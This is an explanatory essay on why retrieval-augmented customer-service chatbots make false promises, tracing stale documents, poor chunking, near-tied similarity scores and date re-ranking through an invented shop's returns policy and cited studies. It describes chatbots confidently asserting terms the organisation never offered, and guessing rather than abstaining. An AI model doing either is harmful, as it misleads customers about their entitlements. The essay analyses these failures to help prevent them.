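# How document retrieval and conflicting instructions lead company chatbots to make false promises

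## How a company's chatbot composes an answer

Companies and public bodies use chatbots to answer questions about prices, refunds, deadlines and entitlements. The replies come from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. The organisation deploying the chatbot often had no part in building the model. It supplies documents and standing instructions, and software around the model combines these each time a customer asks a question.

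Sometimes a chatbot promises a customer something that the organisation does not offer. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) reports that a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. Such a false statement is a hallucinated commitment, meaning a statement by an organisation's AI system that promises or asserts a term, price, right or fact which the organisation never adopted or no longer applies. The definition also covers a chatbot that wrongly refuses a customer something the organisation does offer.

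Hallucinated commitments differ from empty commitments, which Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study in *Empty Commitments*. An empty commitment is a promise of later action that nothing in the system's tools can carry out, such as a reminder from a chatbot that will not run again until the user writes. An engineer can detect an empty commitment from the reply and the chatbot's configuration, but has to compare a hallucinated commitment with the organisation's actual terms. The organisation could often keep a hallucinated commitment, but it never agreed to make it.

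### One shop, one coat

An imaginary clothing shop used to accept returns within 60 days. It now allows 30 days, or 45 for members of its loyalty scheme. The collection that its chatbot searches still includes the page with the 60-day rule. That page is a stale document, meaning a once-correct document that the software can still find after a newer one has replaced it.

A customer writes, "I bought a coat 40 days ago. Can I still return it?" The company gives loyalty members 45 days to return an item and everyone else 30, so the answer depends on whether the customer is a member. A good sales assistant would ask about membership before answering.

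The shop has also written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question and that customers normally do not see. The prompt reads: "You are the shop's customer assistant. Answer only from the documents. Always give a definite answer." Each instruction looks sensible by itself. The first gives the model a role, much as Tang and colleagues set up a support agent for a fictional utility company in their experiments. The other two are compatible as long as the documents settle the question. For the coat, the answer also depends on whether the customer is a member. If the model doesn't know that, it can give a definite answer only by getting the missing fact from outside the documents.

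### From the question to the passages

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a design in which software finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model to answer from. *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a textbook chapter (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes three problems that RAG addresses. Language models make up answers that sound reasonable. They have presumably never read a company's private documents, including the ones its customer service relies on. Their knowledge also stops at the date of their training.

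The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which connected a model to an index of Wikipedia. Part of the appeal was easier maintenance, because knowledge inside a trained model is hard to inspect or revise, whereas anyone can read an index. The paper showed that replacing the index updated what the system could answer. This suits a shop that changes its returns policy every few years, as long as someone updates the index.

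Before any customer uses the chatbot, software cuts each document into passages, also called chunks, which it will store and retrieve as units. Lewis and colleagues used 100-word passages and ended up with 21 million of them. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (Lopez Fune, 2026) gives a typical range of 100 to 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

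Where a document is cut into passages can affect whether the search finds the answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a system on the pattern that industry uses and collected its mistakes. In one case, they asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", because the name was in the previous passage, and the search ranked it too low to retrieve. The search could miss the shop's loyalty rule in the same way if a cut separated "they have 45 days" from the sentence that explains who "they" are.

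A second model then turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. According to Lopez Fune, current embeddings commonly have between 768 and 3,072 numbers. Training teaches the model to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. For example, a sentence about a cat asleep on a sofa gets a list similar to that of a sentence about a dog resting on a couch, and very different from that of a sentence about a falling stock market.

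When the customer's question arrives, the same model embeds it too, and the software measures how closely each passage's list points in the same direction as the question's. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage p,

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match.

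Three numbers per text are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the coat question have the embedding (2, 2, 1), whose length is 3. The old returns policy has (3, 2, 1), with a length of about 3.74. The products add up to 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, and 11 divided by 3 × 3.74 is 0.98. The same sum for the other passages, all with invented numbers, gives this:

| Passage | Embedding | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
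| Old policy: returns within 60 days | (3, 2, 1) | 0.98 |
| Current policy: returns within 30 days | (3, 2, 2) | 0.97 |
| Loyalty scheme: members have 45 days | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 |
| Opening hours | (1, −2, 2) | 0.00 |

The software now keeps only the highest-scoring passages, up to a number the developer sets. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps five, for instance. If the shop keeps two, the model will receive the 60-day rule and the 30-day rule but not the 45-day rule for loyalty members. In some systems, including Leung and colleagues', another language model compares the candidate passages with the question and reorders them before the final cut.

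The search filtered out the opening hours, but the score only measures resemblance to the question. Both policies score almost equally because they are about the same thing. An ordinary embedding does not record when the text was written or how trustworthy its source is, a problem that Xu (2026) tries to solve in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Lopez Fune points out that when the gap between the two best scores is small, a slight disturbance can reverse their order. The gap here is only 0.01, so rewording the customer's question could put the other policy first.

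### From the passages to the reply

The software next combines the system prompt, the selected passages, the conversation so far and the new question into a single text for the model. In a simple case, *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* joins its five passages in document order and gives them to GPT-5 with a one-line instruction to answer from the context. The model has no access to the rest of the shop's files at this point. Developers train models to rank the sources of their instructions, usually with the system prompt on top, but the model cannot use that ranking to determine which of two returns policies is in force.

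The model writes its reply from this text, composing more than it copies. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) gives an example in which one passage puts a company's revenue at $8 million in 2023, another puts it at $10 million in 2024, and the question asks for the percentage increase. The system correctly answers 25%, a figure that appears in neither passage. A system that could only quote would be safer but much less useful. The shop's chatbot needs to do more than quote, because no document mentions a coat bought 40 days ago and the chatbot has to compare 40 days with the limit.

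A chatbot can go wrong when the retrieved passages do not contain the information its reply needs. Kim and colleagues state that if the search misses the relevant information, the model cannot compensate. Lewis and colleagues had earlier found an exception. On one set of general-knowledge questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer. Those questions concerned public facts, which the model could have learned in training. But a shop's current returns period may not have been in the training data, or the data may have included only last year's version.

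It could then abstain, which means admitting that it does not know or passing the question to a person. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why models so often guess instead. Most of the tests by which developers compare models give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstention. Kalai and colleagues would announce a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. An answer that has probability p of being right then earns, on average,

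p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake costs nine points and bluffing stops paying.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" acknowledges that retrieval reduces hallucination, but argues that models are still rewarded for guessing when a search doesn't produce a confident answer. The paper discusses how developers train and test models, but a shop can also encourage guessing through its system prompt. Telling a chatbot to "always give a definite answer" amounts to setting t, the confidence it needs before answering, to zero. The shop presumably added this instruction because someone disliked the hedged replies.

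### Three origins of a false commitment

Suppose the chatbot tells a customer who is not a loyalty member that they can still return the coat. This promise is false, and quite different faults could have produced the same reply.

The source text may have been out of date. The best-scoring passage allows 60 days, and the model correctly concluded from it that 40 days is within the limit. Faithfulness, a common quality measure that Kim and colleagues define as the share of a reply's claims that the retrieved passages support, could therefore be a perfect 1.0. Leung and colleagues sort RAG errors into sixteen types by the stage that caused them, but they deliberately leave out faults in the documents themselves. That is reasonable for engineers debugging a pipeline, but a shop could fix all sixteen types of error and still promise 60 days.

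The system may also have failed to use the right text even though it existed. The search may have missed the 30-day passage, or the model may have received the loyalty passage and applied 45 days to everybody. Leung and colleagues asked a system which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The search found the passage showing that one of them got eight years, but the reordering step placed it below the cut-off, and the reply named the other defendant, who got four.

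The remaining possibility is that the model added something that no text contained. It might write that the shop makes an exception for unworn coats with a receipt. Plenty of real shops have similar rules, so the invention would sound normal. In another example from Leung and colleagues, the system was asked how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but contained nothing about fundraising. The system stated as fact that the company had raised no funds that month.

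One of these faults can also lead to another. When the search misses a passage, the model may invent the missing information, so one false sentence can have two causes. Classifications made for other purposes can make the causes harder to tell apart. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) has one category for replies that misuse what the search returned, and another that covers both fabricated rules and outdated information. That is enough for grading replies against the current policy, but the shop needs finer categories because deleting an old page, repairing the search and restraining the model are separate jobs. The conversation alone will rarely show which one is needed, so the shop also needs a record of the passages the model received.

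### Why the reply reads as policy

The customer has no record of where the chatbot's wording came from. The reply appears on the shop's website, under the shop's name, in complete and courteous sentences. A sentence taken from the current policy looks the same as one taken from the old policy or one the chatbot made up.

A chatbot's tone mostly doesn't show whether its answer is reliable. Language models often give a very wrong answer "with complete certainty", as Jurafsky and Martin put it, because the confidence they express is a poor guide to their accuracy. Training may make this worse. Developers adjust models using the judgments of human raters, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), those raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can be rated above an admission of ignorance. This evidence comes from paid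 raters, but shoppers seem likely to favor confident answers too, since someone who gets a clear yes to a question about returns has little reason to check the policy page.

One remedy is for the RAG system to display the passage behind its answer, which Jurafsky and Martin note helps users trust a correct reply and spot a wrong one. This would work well against an invented exception for unworn coats, since there would be no passage to show. It could easily backfire with the stale document, because the customer would click through to a page on the shop's own site, see 60 days in writing, and trust the wrong answer more.

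## Outdated documents that are still retrieved

When the shop cut its returns period from 60 days to 30, someone presumably updated the returns page the same day. But the chatbot searches stored passages, not the live page, and the old rule stays in those passages until someone removes it.

### How old text survives

Outdated documents usually remain retrievable for mundane reasons. The shop may have put the new policy at a new web address and left the old page online. Someone may have pasted the 60-day rule into a help page, a staff handbook and a Christmas newsletter, and whoever edits the official policy is unlikely to remember every copy. Xu describes company document collections as mixtures of official databases, outdated wiki pages, year-old chat threads and provisional meeting notes.

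Even a careful edit takes effect only after the software has split and embedded the changed text again. If the shop rebuilds its index every Sunday, a policy change on a Monday leaves the chatbot wrong for six days. Companies have a reason to wait, because embedding costs money and a simple system re-embeds a whole document after any edit. Xu simulated a one-word change to each of 60 policies. A system that re-embedded everything it stored for the affected policy needed an average of 4.35 new embeddings per edit, while a system that replaced only the changed passage needed one. Measurements of how far companies' indexes lag behind their documents are hard to find, so it is unclear how much of the problem comes from delay.

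Some organisations need to keep outdated documents. *Chronological Knowledge Retrieval* (Kostis, Sanchiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for the minutes of a Belgian construction project, 60 documents covering January 2022 to June 2024. Later meetings often overrode earlier decisions, but project managers still needed the old minutes because they wanted to trace when a decision changed and who changed it.

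### Why the search barely separates 30 days from 60

In the coat example, the two returns policies scored almost equally. Xu describes, but does not measure, the same problem with a policy amended from 30 days to 60. The two versions share nearly every word, and a customer who writes about a coat bought 40 days ago mentions neither 30 nor 60 days.

Naming the right version in the question may not help either. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) asked an ordinary RAG system about the status of a function in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a widely used programming tool. The search returned similar passages from versions 14, 15 and 16, and those from the wrong versions misled the model. In later work on British statutes, the researchers compared the 2012 and 2022 versions of part of the Localism Act 2011 and found that only 4 of 351 non-empty lines differed. That pair was unusually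 close (a typical pair differed in about a fifth of its lines), but changing a returns period is a similarly small edit.

Suppose the shop's collection also contains an old help page that someone wrote in question form, so that it resembles the customer's message even more closely than the policies do. The scores and years are again invented:

| Passage | Year | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
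| Old help page: "Can I return my coat? Yes, within 60 days" | 2022 | 0.99 |
| Old policy: returns within 60 days | 2021 | 0.98 |
| Current policy: returns within 30 days | 2025 | 0.97 |
| Loyalty scheme: members have 45 days | 2024 | 0.89 |

If the software keeps two passages, both contain the 60-day rule. The model receives no sign that a newer rule exists, and the two passages appear to confirm each other, so it tells the customer that the shop will take the coat back.

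### One old document against a correct answer

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested whether a capable model resists an outdated rule when it has learned the current one in training. The test used 317 "knowledge reversals", questions whose official answer has changed: 87 from medicine, 100 from law, 60 from software and 70 from the policies of online platforms. For example, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled its *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. For each question, the researchers took the current and superseded answers from dated official sources and wrote a short document supporting each.

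They count an answer as poisoned only if the model answers correctly without any document and then fails after receiving the outdated one. Let E be the set of questions that a model answers correctly unaided. For question i in that set, let aᵢ be its answer after receiving the old document and yᵢ the current correct answer. The poisoning rate is

P = (1/|E|) × Σ 1[aᵢ ≠ yᵢ]

where |E| is the number of questions in the set, and the bracketed term is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Questions that the model got wrong from the start do not enter the calculation, so the rate isolates the harm that retrieval does.

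In the neutral condition, the model received one line with the year and the old recommendation, and no advice on how to use it. This made 16 of Llama-3.1-8B's 53 correct medical answers wrong (30%), and 19 of Qwen2.5-7B's 51 (37%). When the researchers added an instruction to "follow the dated documentation" if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none. When the researchers instead introduced the old document as the "most current" documentation, without telling the model to follow it, Qwen's rate rose from 37% in the neutral condition to 61%, while Llama's barely changed.

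These are small models from 2024, and the headline figures cover only medicine. The questions about platform policies are closer to questions about a shop's returns rules. On the policy questions, the neutral document flipped 41% of Qwen's correct answers and 15% of Llama's, and the instruction to follow it raised the rates to 54% and 42%. These figures are less certain because they rest on 37 and 48 questions, and the automatic judge agreed with human graders on 84% of policy answers, against 96% in medicine. Larger models were not reliably safer. Llama-3.1-70B had both the lowest rate in the comparison across domains, 17% in software, and the highest, 91% in medicine, both with the instruction to follow the document.

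An April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in every domain correctly by itself, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, or 89%. The rate was far lower in the other domains: 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. Ahmed and colleagues do not state which prompt GPT-5.5 received, but the wording of their appendix suggests it was told to follow the document. It is therefore safer to compare the 89% with the small models' 66% and 75%, and the result is little evidence of how GPT-5.5 would behave under a neutral prompt.

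Given current documents and the same instruction to follow them, the models corrected between 97% and 100% of the medical answers they had got wrong unaided, and kept all the right ones. A company wants this behavior from its chatbot, since there would otherwise be little point in giving it documents. But the models also followed the outdated documents much of the time.

The shop's risk is probably higher than the poisoning rates suggest. Its system prompt includes "Answer only from the documents", which resembles the researchers' instruction. If the model never learned the shop's current returns period, it also has no correct answer for the old page to overturn, so the formula would exclude the coat question.

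### A date is weaker than an end date

The poisoning test compares documents that recommend different things. Ahmed and colleagues ran a second test, in which the document stayed the same, to find out whether models take account of time at all. They picked 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old rule stopped applying. Each model saw the same old document, question and two possible answers twice, once with a prompt giving a date when the rule was still in force and once with a date after it had been replaced.

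A model that uses the dates properly should choose the old answer in the first case and the new one in the second. The researchers measured this as

G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

where R is the share of cases in which the model picks the old answer. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0. They repeated the test with the rule's end date written out, either in a sentence or in a small table.

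| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Dates alone did little to help any of the models. When the prompt included the end date, the two large models switched answers almost every time, but the small models still failed in most cases.

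The models did poorly with dates alone, but an old date is weak evidence that a rule has lapsed, since many rules on a company's website are several years old and still in force. A model that disregarded every old document would miss rules that still apply. The large models did well once they were told that the rule had ended. This is useful to a shop with a capable model, because somebody there knows when the 60-day rule ended and can write it down.

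Asking the model to judge whether a document is out of date looks less promising. In a separate experiment, the two small models labelled each medical document as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated documents superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen labelled 76 of the outdated documents uncertain and only one superseded. When instructed to follow the document, both models failed on roughly two thirds or more of the questions where their own label had been a warning. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so neither model had its own warning in the prompt when it answered.

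### When the passages contradict each other

If the shop keeps three passages instead of two, the model receives the current policy along with both copies of the old one. The passages then conflict, and the model could answer with either 30 days or 60. Parts of a company's website can also contradict each other, as Air Canada's chatbot and its page on bereavement fares did, though nobody established that an old document was the cause.

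*Contradictions in Context* (Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues, 2025) studied conflicts between retrieved documents in medicine. The researchers took six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines from Australian patient leaflets and collected abstracts of medical papers from 1975 to 2025. Five open models answered using five abstracts at a time, which were either the closest match, the most contradictory or the least contradictory. The answers were scored partly by how many words they shared with the official leaflet. The paper reports that this score fell by 18.2% on average with the most contradictory abstracts, but the figures in its own table show a drop of about 12%.

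Even that overstates the effect of contradiction, because the least contradictory abstracts also scored about 9% worse than the closest matches on the same calculation. Much of the loss may therefore come from using less relevant abstracts, with the contradictions adding a few points. Word overlap is also a crude measure, because an answer can reproduce most of a leaflet's wording and still get the dose wrong.

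Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, used stronger models and a more controlled design. They gave models fixed sets of web pages that always included the evidence for the right answer, and varied the misleading pages. With only the correct evidence, GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of 144 questions correctly. Adding outdated pages lowered its accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, while adding a mixture of outdated pages and pages about a similar question lowered it by 15.3. For example, a question might ask who has won the most Album of the Year awards in any role, while a misleading page covers which artist has won the most.

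The researchers then added old pages they had given new dates, and pages in which a language model had replaced true names with false ones. The loss grew to 27.8 points, or 36.8 when they also hid the web addresses that might have revealed an unreliable source. Old pages with new dates are a shop's main worry, more than fabricated news, because a website may well give a page the current date when someone corrects a typo on it.

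The 6.3-point effect is much smaller than the effects Ahmed and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and questions, but a more basic difference is that Ahmed and colleagues' main test gave the model only the outdated document, whereas Hu and colleagues always supplied the correct evidence too and ran their models with high reasoning effort. Hu and colleagues also found that adding more outdated pages, or moving the correct one, made no significant difference for GPT-5.4-mini. For the shop, this suggests that giving the model the 30-day policy matters more than removing every copy of the old one. Supplying the correct policy still doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because the models relied heavily on surface details. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of the correct and outdated pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by a further 7.3 points.

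### Searching by version

Huwiler and colleagues designed VersionRAG to keep the wrong version of a document from reaching the model. While building the index, the system uses a language model to extract each document's title and version number. It then links the versions of each document in order and records what changed between consecutive versions, using either a published list of changes or a line-by-line comparison. When a user asks a question, the model classifies it as a request for a document's content, a list of its versions or the history of a change. If the question names a version, the system searches only passages from that version.

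With DeepSeek-R1 70B, VersionRAG correctly answered 90% of 100 questions about 34 software documents, and an ordinary RAG system answered 58%. On questions about the content of a named version, the scores were 100% and 55%. The advantage shrank with weaker models. GPT-4o mini scored 79% with VersionRAG and 53% without, and Llama 3 8B scored 55% and 47%. This is partly because Llama identified the type of question correctly only 76% of the time, compared with 92% for DeepSeek, and VersionRAG uses the wrong search method when the type is misidentified.

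The 32-point gain overstates how much the method would help a shop. Forty of the 100 questions were about which versions existed or when something had changed, and an ordinary RAG system has no mechanism for answering either kind. On the other 60, which were about content, the method scored 93.3% and ordinary RAG 76.6%, which is still a large improvement. The method's overall score of 90% came from a small test, but a later test on 869 software questions gave a similar result, about 87%.

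The greater difficulty is that customers asking about a returns policy do not name its version, as a programmer might when asking about Node.js 15.14.0. The shop would have to tell the software to search only the policy now in force. VersionRAG also needs to find version information in a document's opening pages, and a help page into which someone once pasted the 60-day rule would have none.

### Ranking newer documents higher

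A cheaper remedy is to let the date count towards a passage's score. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker that takes the four closest matches and scores each as

0.5 × cosine + 0.5 × recency

where recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. A document gets another 0.1 if it contains explicit wording about one rule superseding another.

For the coat, with years from 2021 to 2025 and no such wording, the current policy scores 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.985. The loyalty rule from 2024 gets 0.82, the old help page 0.62 and the old policy 0.49. The software now keeps the 30-day and 45-day rules, the two that the model needs.

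The measured benefit was smaller than this example suggests. Ahmed and colleagues built an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question, and had Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o answer the questions on law and medicine. With accurate dates, re-ranking lowered the poisoning rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, a statistically significant change in three of the four comparisons, but the rate remained between 53% and 61%. Poisoning had fallen to zero in an idealized version of the experiment, which the researchers rightly warn against treating as a realistic estimate.

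Without dates, the benefit nearly vanished, and one of the four rates got slightly worse. With incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document. Hu and colleagues also tested re-ranking by date and relevance on three models and four mixtures of misleading pages. It beat giving the model all the pages in only 3 of 12 cases. They had better results when a reasoning model first checked each document for relevance and reliability. When the mixture included redated and fabricated pages and the web addresses were visible, this step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% but lowered the score of GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller open model, from 34.8% to 19.8%.

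Recency can also outweigh relevance, as Kostis and colleagues found when they worked with the construction minutes. The shop's opening hours, for example, have a cosine of 0.00 with the coat question, but if someone updated them in 2025, the formula would give them 0.5, just ahead of the old returns policy. Only the preliminary cut to the four closest matches excludes them. Kostis and colleagues abandoned recency weighting and searched each period of the project separately, so that the answer lists what the minutes recorded in each period. That suits a project manager who wants the history of a decision, but not a customer who wants one answer about a coat.

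The newest document may be relevant but not in force. Suppose that in 2026 a manager saves a draft proposing a 90-day returns period, and the indexing software picks it up. If its cosine is also 0.97, the draft scores 0.985. The current policy is no longer the newest document, so its recency drops to 0.8 and its score to 0.885. The chatbot would then offer customers 90 days, which the shop has never allowed.

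Informal messages cause the same problem. Xu built an artificial collection of company policies and added recent chat messages containing wrong figures. On questions where one of these messages contradicted the real policy, plain search chose the right passage 61.9% of the time. Xu's full scoring method, which combines age with the authority of the source and other signals, did no better. Adding only age to plain search raised this to 71.4%.

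A new document can also be incomplete. The construction minutes often shortened earlier decisions to save space, so the latest entry on a subject might omit conditions that still applied. Similarly, if the shop's newest page were a banner reading "30-day returns on everything", it would be wrong for every loyalty member even though it was newer than the loyalty page.

### End dates and deletion

All these failures come from using a document's age to judge whether its rules still apply. A better system would record when each rule starts and stops applying, as Xu's method does by attaching a validity period to every passage. Within that period, the passage's time score starts at 1 and halves every 30 days; outside it, the score is 0.05. On questions about the current rule in Xu's artificial collection, plain search ranked a superseded passage first 35% of the time, and adding the time score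 cut this to 6.7%. The test used simple word matching instead of the learned embeddings that most chatbots rely on, so the exact figures may differ for those chatbots.

The default formula keeps halving the time score of a rule that is still in force. After about 130 days, the score drops below 0.05, and from then on it is lower than the score of an expired rule. Returns policies usually last for years, so a shop using this method should keep the validity period and drop the halving.

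Validity dates also help when the newest policy is the wrong one to apply. Suppose the shop had cut its returns period only three weeks ago, and only for purchases from that day on. A coat bought 40 days ago would still fall under the old 60-day rule, so a chatbot that relied on the newest page would wrongly refuse the return. Xu included questions about what a rule had been on a past date. Plain search got 1.7% of them right, and search with the time score got 71.7% right. To find the right policy for the coat, the chatbot would have to search by the purchase date, which the customer has supplied.

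The dates should appear in the text the model receives as well as in the search software's records. The results of Ahmed and colleagues support using a plain sentence such as "This 60-day rule applied only to purchases before 1 March 2025", at least for large models. The shop would need to attach the sentence to every passage of the old policy, because a notice at the top of a page can end up in a different passage from the rule it qualifies. Someone also has to find the other copies of the rule, because the old help page will carry no end date unless a person realizes that it contains the rule.

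Deletion is simpler, and it is the better choice when the old rule no longer applies to anyone. The software cannot retrieve a passage that is no longer in the index, so this remedy does not depend on the model's ability to reason about dates. But it too misses forgotten copies, so the shop should search its whole collection for "60 days", not just the returns page.

Xu argues against deleting anything, because regulated organisations must be able to explain why an answer changed. They can keep old documents without letting the chatbot search them. The shop could move the old policy to a dated archive for its staff, who will need it if a customer disputes which rule applied when they bought the coat.

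## Passages that match the question but do not answer it

Suppose the shop has deleted every copy of the 60-day rule. Its chatbot now searches only current, accurate pages, but it can still promise a return that the shop will refuse.

A passage can closely match a question without containing the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a mistyped address or a deleted page can cause a 404 error is highly relevant to this question, but it does not mention a laboratory.

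The distinction comes from *Sufficient Context*, earlier work at Google by Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024). The paper defines passages as sufficient context for a question if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in them. Software can apply this definition while a customer waits, because doing so doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But a false passage can also be sufficient, as the old 60-day page would have been.

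### A rule for a different customer

Suppose the shop also has a help page for loyalty members and a page about sending coats back by post. Both are accurate. The scores are invented, as before:

| Passage | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|
| Members' help page: "Loyalty members can return a coat within 45 days" | 0.99 |
| Delivery page: how to send a coat back by post | 0.98 |
| Current policy: returns within 30 days | 0.97 |
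| Loyalty scheme terms: members have 45 days | 0.89 |

If the software keeps two passages, the model receives the members' help page and the postal instructions. Because 40 days is within the help page's 45-day limit, the model replies that the customer can return the coat, perhaps adding the address for the parcel. Both passages are accurate, but the 45-day limit applies only to loyalty members. This customer is not a member, and the 30-day limit passed ten days ago.

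Even if the 30-day policy were also retrieved, the model could not determine which rule applies without the customer's membership status. Joren and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone asks what sport Mia plays and the passages describe one Mia who plays basketball and another who plays volleyball. They count these passages as sufficient, since a reply can cover both people. By that reasoning, the two returns rules are sufficient for the question about the coat, and a good reply would be "yes if you are a loyalty member, otherwise no". But the shop's system prompt requires a definite answer, which pushes the model to pick one rule.

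Legal texts have the same problem. *StrucChunk* (2026), a study of search in legislation, notes that India's Code of Civil Procedure has a "Rule 1" in 51 different Orders, so a search for one can easily return another. In the EU's data protection law, Recital 47 discusses "legitimate interests" at length, so it closely resembles a question about the conditions in Article 6(1)(f), even though the recital only explains the law and does not set those conditions. Similarly, a blog post about the shop's relaxed approach to returns could match a customer's question without stating the return conditions.

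### An exception in another passage

A rule and its exception can end up in separate passages. Suppose the loyalty terms read, "Members have 45 days to return an item. Sale items must come back within 30 days." If the software splits the text between these sentences, the search may find only the first. The chatbot would then wrongly promise 45 days to a member who bought a coat in the sale, even though it used the rule for members.

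*StrucChunk* describes a bad cut in India's Code of Criminal Procedure. The software started a new passage after 512 tokens, at the boundary between sections 167(1) and 167(2). The passage on detention under section 167(2)(a) began "(a) where he is accused", without a section number, and the search did not rank it in the top five. A reader would at least notice that the beginning of that passage was missing. The shop's passage is a complete sentence, so nothing in it shows a person or a model that an exception follows.

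Some documents state a rule in one place and its exceptions in another. *RAGSmith* (2025) gives the example of a manual that describes a safety override in section 2.3 and the exceptions to it in Appendix B. Similarly, according to *Chunking German Legal Code* (2026), one provision of the German Civil Code may set a rule and another define the exception. Splitting these documents more carefully cannot keep the rule and its exception together, so the search has to find both passages.

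There is little evidence on how models respond when a retrieved passage contains only part of a rule. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tests how models use retrieved text, but only three of its 114 questions involve passages with missing parts.

### Missing passages and scattered answers

In the coat example, the search ranked the 30-day policy third and the software kept only two passages, so the policy was left out. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, measured how often a modern search leaves out the passage needed to answer a question. They wrote 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft from its wiki. The search could use only the wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, which answers 700 of the questions. The other 300 are about things the wiki covered only later.

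For the answerable questions, the five retrieved passages included the one with the answer 91.0% of the time. This slightly overstates how well retrieval would work for a shop, which cannot discard its customers' questions. The researchers had already discarded questions whose answers a more thorough search, with ten passages and re-ranking, could not find.

The search is more likely to miss a needed passage when an answer depends on several. A complete answer about the coat needs the general 30-day limit, the 45-day rule for members and the exception for sale items. If the search found each passage with probability 0.91, independently of the others, it would find all three about 75% of the time (0.91³).

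Some answers also require searches in a particular order. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes an employee who asks for the specifications of a project's server. The project documents contain only the server's ID, which the system then has to look up in another database. The coat example requires a similar step, because the shop keeps membership records in its customer database, not in its policies.

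A model may combine documents incorrectly even when retrieval finds all of them. Itai and colleagues supplied the necessary documents for 54 questions about invented companies and people. Most of the questions required two skills, such as reading a table and drawing an inference from it. They created most of the test's other questions by removing the evidence from these 54. No model scored above 90% on the whole test.

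### Why related passages lead to invented answers

When the passages leave a gap, the model could say so. Joren and colleagues tested five models from 2024 on 115 difficult questions, after people had judged whether the passages for each were sufficient:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Abstained, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
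| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Only 52 questions had insufficient passages, so small differences between models mean little. All five models abstained on at least half of those questions but still answered 15% to 40% of them incorrectly.

The researchers also argued that adding passages makes models less willing to abstain. On one set of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained 84.1% of the time without passages and 52% with them. Some of that drop is desirable, because the passages answered many of the questions. Rashtchian and Juan report that wrong answers from Google's open Gemma model rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. The first figure covers all the questions, but the second covers only those for which the passages fell short,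 which were probably harder to begin with.

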